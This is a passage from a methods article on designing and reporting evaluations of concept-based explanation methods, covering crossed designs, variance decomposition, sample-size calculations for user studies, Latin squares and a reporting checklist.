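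Synthetic data can show that a cause is sufficient to produce a failure, but not how common that cause is elsewhere. Skirzyński and colleagues present their benchmarks as a way to diagnose models, not to rank them, and expect a finding to carry over only when the real task shares the mechanism behind it. They also warn that accuracy on real data may be lower. The test robots' parts vary independently, whereas objects such as beds and lamps tend to occur together. The researchers also chose how much weight to give knees, and with a weight of zero, the language model's blind spot would have done little harm.

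### Crossing methods with datasets

With real data, where researchers can't control the generator, they can use a crossed design, which tests every method with every probe dataset, concept list and group of readers. Comparing two results that differ in only one of these factors shows the effect of that factor under those conditions. Repeating the comparison under other conditions shows whether there is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the others.

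A study that asks whether method A explains a scene classifier better than method B could proceed like this:

1. Choose the outcome in advance, for example how often an explanation reproduces the network's answer.
2. Match concept names across datasets, so that "bus" and "autobus" count as one concept, and draw equally many images from each.
3. Check the materials before comparing methods. The last-layer ceiling test and learnability scores show what each dataset can support, the false-positive test checks concept vectors, and baselines with random parts do the same for sparse autoencoders.
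4. Run every combination at least ten times, with new data splits, comparison images and random seeds each time.
5. Estimate how much of the variation comes from each factor and each interaction.

Suppose step 4 gives these averages (the numbers are invented):

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Method B | 70% | 66% | 68% |
| Average | 75% | 63% | 69% |

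A is better on dataset 1 and B on dataset 2. A simple model splits each result $y$ for method $m$, dataset $d$ and run $r$ into parts:

$$y_{mdr}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_d+(\alpha\beta)_{md}+\varepsilon_{mdr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ the effect of the method, $\beta_d$ the effect of the dataset, $(\alpha\beta)_{md}$ their interaction and $\varepsilon_{mdr}$ the random variation between runs. For method A on dataset 1, the average is 69 + 1 + 6 + 4 = 80. In every cell, the method raises or lowers the average by 1 point, the dataset by 6 and the interaction by 4. Squaring these gives 1, 36 and 16, so the method accounts for about 2% of the variation between the four averages, the dataset for 68% and the interaction for 30%. With real results, one would first subtract the part of each share expected from random variation between runs.

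A's average lead of two points can still be statistically significant. If individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points and each cell has ten runs, the standard error of the lead is about 0.95 and the p-value is about 0.04. But that result applies only to these two datasets, where A's leads are +10 and −6 points. If they are treated as a sample of the datasets someone might use, a 95% interval for the average lead runs from roughly −100 to +104 points. Running each combination 1,000 times would hardly narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only two datasets.

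Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, uses such estimates to plan the next study. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains the procedure for language models that grade texts. A first study estimates the variation from each source, and a "decision study" then calculates how reliable the average would be with more prompts, models or runs. The calculation depends on the claim, because a dataset that is easier for every method doesn't affect the methods' ranking but does affect a statement such as "the explanations reproduce 80% of answers".

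### Where the variation was in real studies

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied this theory to a language model's concept direction for whether it is being tested. Researchers usually find this direction by taking the difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. They then measure how well the direction separates new examples and treat the result as a property of the model.

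Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text the same throughout. Across four models from the Qwen2.5 family, the choice of model accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the score. Three pairs that differed only in the "ordinary use" prompt gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 between score and model size, so a researcher who tested only one pair could have reported any of these correlations.

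Much of the remaining variation was an interaction between prompts and models, meaning that the ranking of the models depended on the prompts used. A comparison with one pair of prompts had a reliability of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test examples would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541. For image concepts, the choice of comparison photographs plays a role like that of the prompts, so a study with one comparison set may benefit more from adding comparison sets than from adding test images.

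The 0.8% applies to these four models and 36 pairs. Models that differed more would account for a larger share, and prompts that differed less would leave less variation to explain. Four models is also a small sample for estimating a variance, and Noël gives no intervals for the shares.

The choice of readers can affect a study's results as much as the choice of prompts. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had chosen for sentences. Differences between the raters accounted for 22.1% of the variation, the sentence for 18.8% and the language model for 0.7%. One model moved from first place to last depending on which rater was left out. A concept study that averages over three readers could be just as sensitive to who those readers are.

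A study also needs to separate out the effect of the random seed. Chanin divided the variation in 34 measures of sparse autoencoders among the autoencoder variant, the training seed and the point in training. The variant's share was clearly larger than chance would produce for only seven of the measures.

### How many readers a study needs

A user study should begin with the smallest difference that would matter in practice. For two groups of equal size, *Statistical primer* gives the number of people per group as

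$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between people. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the two $z$ values are 1.960 and 0.842. With a difference of 5 points and a spread of 25, the formula gives

$$n=\frac{2\cdot 25^2\cdot 2.802^2}{5^2}\approx 392.6,$$

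or about 392 people per group, 393 after rounding up. At the same spread, groups of 25 people, as in most of the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, have about an 11% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and the difference would have to be about 20 points for the chance to reach 80%.

Detecting an interaction takes more participants than detecting a difference of the same size between two groups. Suppose researchers want to test whether the advantage of concepts over example photographs is 5 points larger for experts than for novices. The estimate combines four groups instead of two, so each group needs about 785 people, more than 3,100 in total.

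Few studies report this calculation. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that studies averaged 34.5 users and that 21 purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer.

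A power analysis gives a useful sample size only if the difference it assumes is realistic. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports its full calculation, in which a "medium" effect required 53 people in each of six conditions, or 318 in total. The study kept 316 after attention checks. With two groups and a spread of 25 points, a medium effect would be 12.5 points, so a study planned this way would often miss a difference of 5 points. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) advises against relying on conventional effect sizes or taking the expected difference from a small pilot study.

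*OpenHEXAI* (2024) shows how calculating a sample size from the observed difference can mislead. Using results from one user-study design, it calculated a required sample of 154 people for a dataset about credit and 22,395 for another, RCDV. It concludes that RCDV gives much noisier results. But the required sample also grows very large when the observed difference is close to zero, so 22,395 may only mean that the explanations made little difference on RCDV. Calculating both samples for the same difference, such as 5 points, would show how much noisier RCDV is.

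Testing each person with both explanations requires far fewer people. If a person's two scores correlate at 0.5, the example with a 5-point difference and a spread of 25 requires about 200 people in total instead of nearly 800. But people may carry over what they learned from the first explanation, so half should start with each one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) used such a design for another kind of explanation. It included cases with no explanation, and its statistical model accounted for the dataset, the model and each analyst's experience.

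The number of photographs also limits how precisely a study can measure A's advantage over B. If that advantage varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 15 points, showing everyone the same ten photographs contributes a standard error of 4.7 points, however many people take part. With 100 photographs, it would be 1.5 points. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, such as 40 people who each respond to 40 items. Accuracy may require a different number, but each group in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues gave only 250 answers.

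### When a full crossing costs too much

Three methods, three datasets and three concept lists make 27 combinations, and running each one ten times makes 270 runs. That is practical when a computer does the scoring, but testing each combination with two groups of 393 readers would take more than 21,000 people.

A sensible compromise is to score every combination by computer and test only a few with readers. If the claim is that A beats B, the reader tests could compare A and B on the two datasets where the computed scores disagree most about which is better. The researchers should choose these combinations before seeing any human results, report which reader group they tested, and limit their conclusion to that group.

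Changing one factor at a time from a fixed starting point requires even fewer combinations, seven instead of 27, but it can't detect interactions. In the invented table, a researcher who starts with A on dataset 1, then tests B on dataset 1 and A on dataset 2, would find that A scores ten points higher than B on dataset 1 but wouldn't learn that B scores higher on dataset 2.

A Latin square is another way to save effort. It covers three methods (A, B and C) in nine combinations:

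| | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | A | B | C |
| Dataset 2 | B | C | A |
| Dataset 3 | C | A | B |

The design tests each method once with each dataset and once with each list. But if list 2 suits dataset 1 especially well, method B will look better than it is, because only B was tested with that pair. This makes the design risky when interactions are likely, as they are between methods and probe datasets.

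A Latin square works better for assigning photographs to participants. The reading experiment in *Attention extends beyond single words in beginning readers* used one to show every word in all six conditions, but only once to each participant. In a concept study, the same design would pair each photograph with every type of explanation without anyone seeing it twice.

A small pilot can help researchers decide which factors to vary less in the main study. If ten runs of each combination show that concept lists hardly matter but datasets do, the main study can keep one list and add datasets. Few image datasets have suitable concept labels, so researchers may have to create variants of existing ones, such as a version of Pascal with ADE20k's base rates. These variants can test a suspected cause, but they share photographs and annotators with the originals, so they are not a sample of new datasets.

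### What to report

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposes a standard five-part description for every explanation method, covering what the method applies to, how people use it, how understandable its explanations are, what risks it creates and how its makers tested it. Several entries are directly relevant to confounds. They cover whether an explanation depends on the model, a dataset or both, the effect of correlated features, the knowledge readers need, and whether repeated runs give the same explanation. The sheet should also specify whether it describes the algorithm or a particular implementation.

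A fact sheet describes a method in general, whereas base rates, concept lists and readers change from one experiment to the next. A concept study therefore needs a further sheet of its own:

| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Network | Version, training data and the layer explained |
| Probe dataset | Source, number of images, overlap with the training data, base rate of each concept, and whether labels describe the image or the class |
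| Concepts | Full list, merged or dropped names, number of positive examples and learnability score for each |
| Method | Code, settings, comparison examples, random seeds and number of runs |
| Controls | Results of the ceiling test, random baselines and empty corrections, where they apply |
| Readers | Number in each group, background, recruitment, pay, instructions, and how the researchers chose the photographs |
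| Analysis | Difference the study could detect, exact statistical test, and the result for every combination with its uncertainty |

Several entries on readers and statistical tests follow *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) shows why studies should report effect sizes alongside p-values. It tested whether the choice of explanation method affected four ratings of explanations written by language models. After correction for multiple tests, the effect was significant for only one rating, and the method accounted for about 1.8% of that rating's variation.

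Details that seem too minor to report can affect the results more than the model does. Noël reran the analysis in 12 ways, all consistent with the published descriptions. The versions differed in details such as which layers counted, whether blank tokens were dropped and how the prompt file marked line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation, more than any other single source. Publishing the code shows which choices a study made, and publishing the concept vectors and individual scores lets others test alternatives. Noël could reanalyse two earlier studies only because such files were public.
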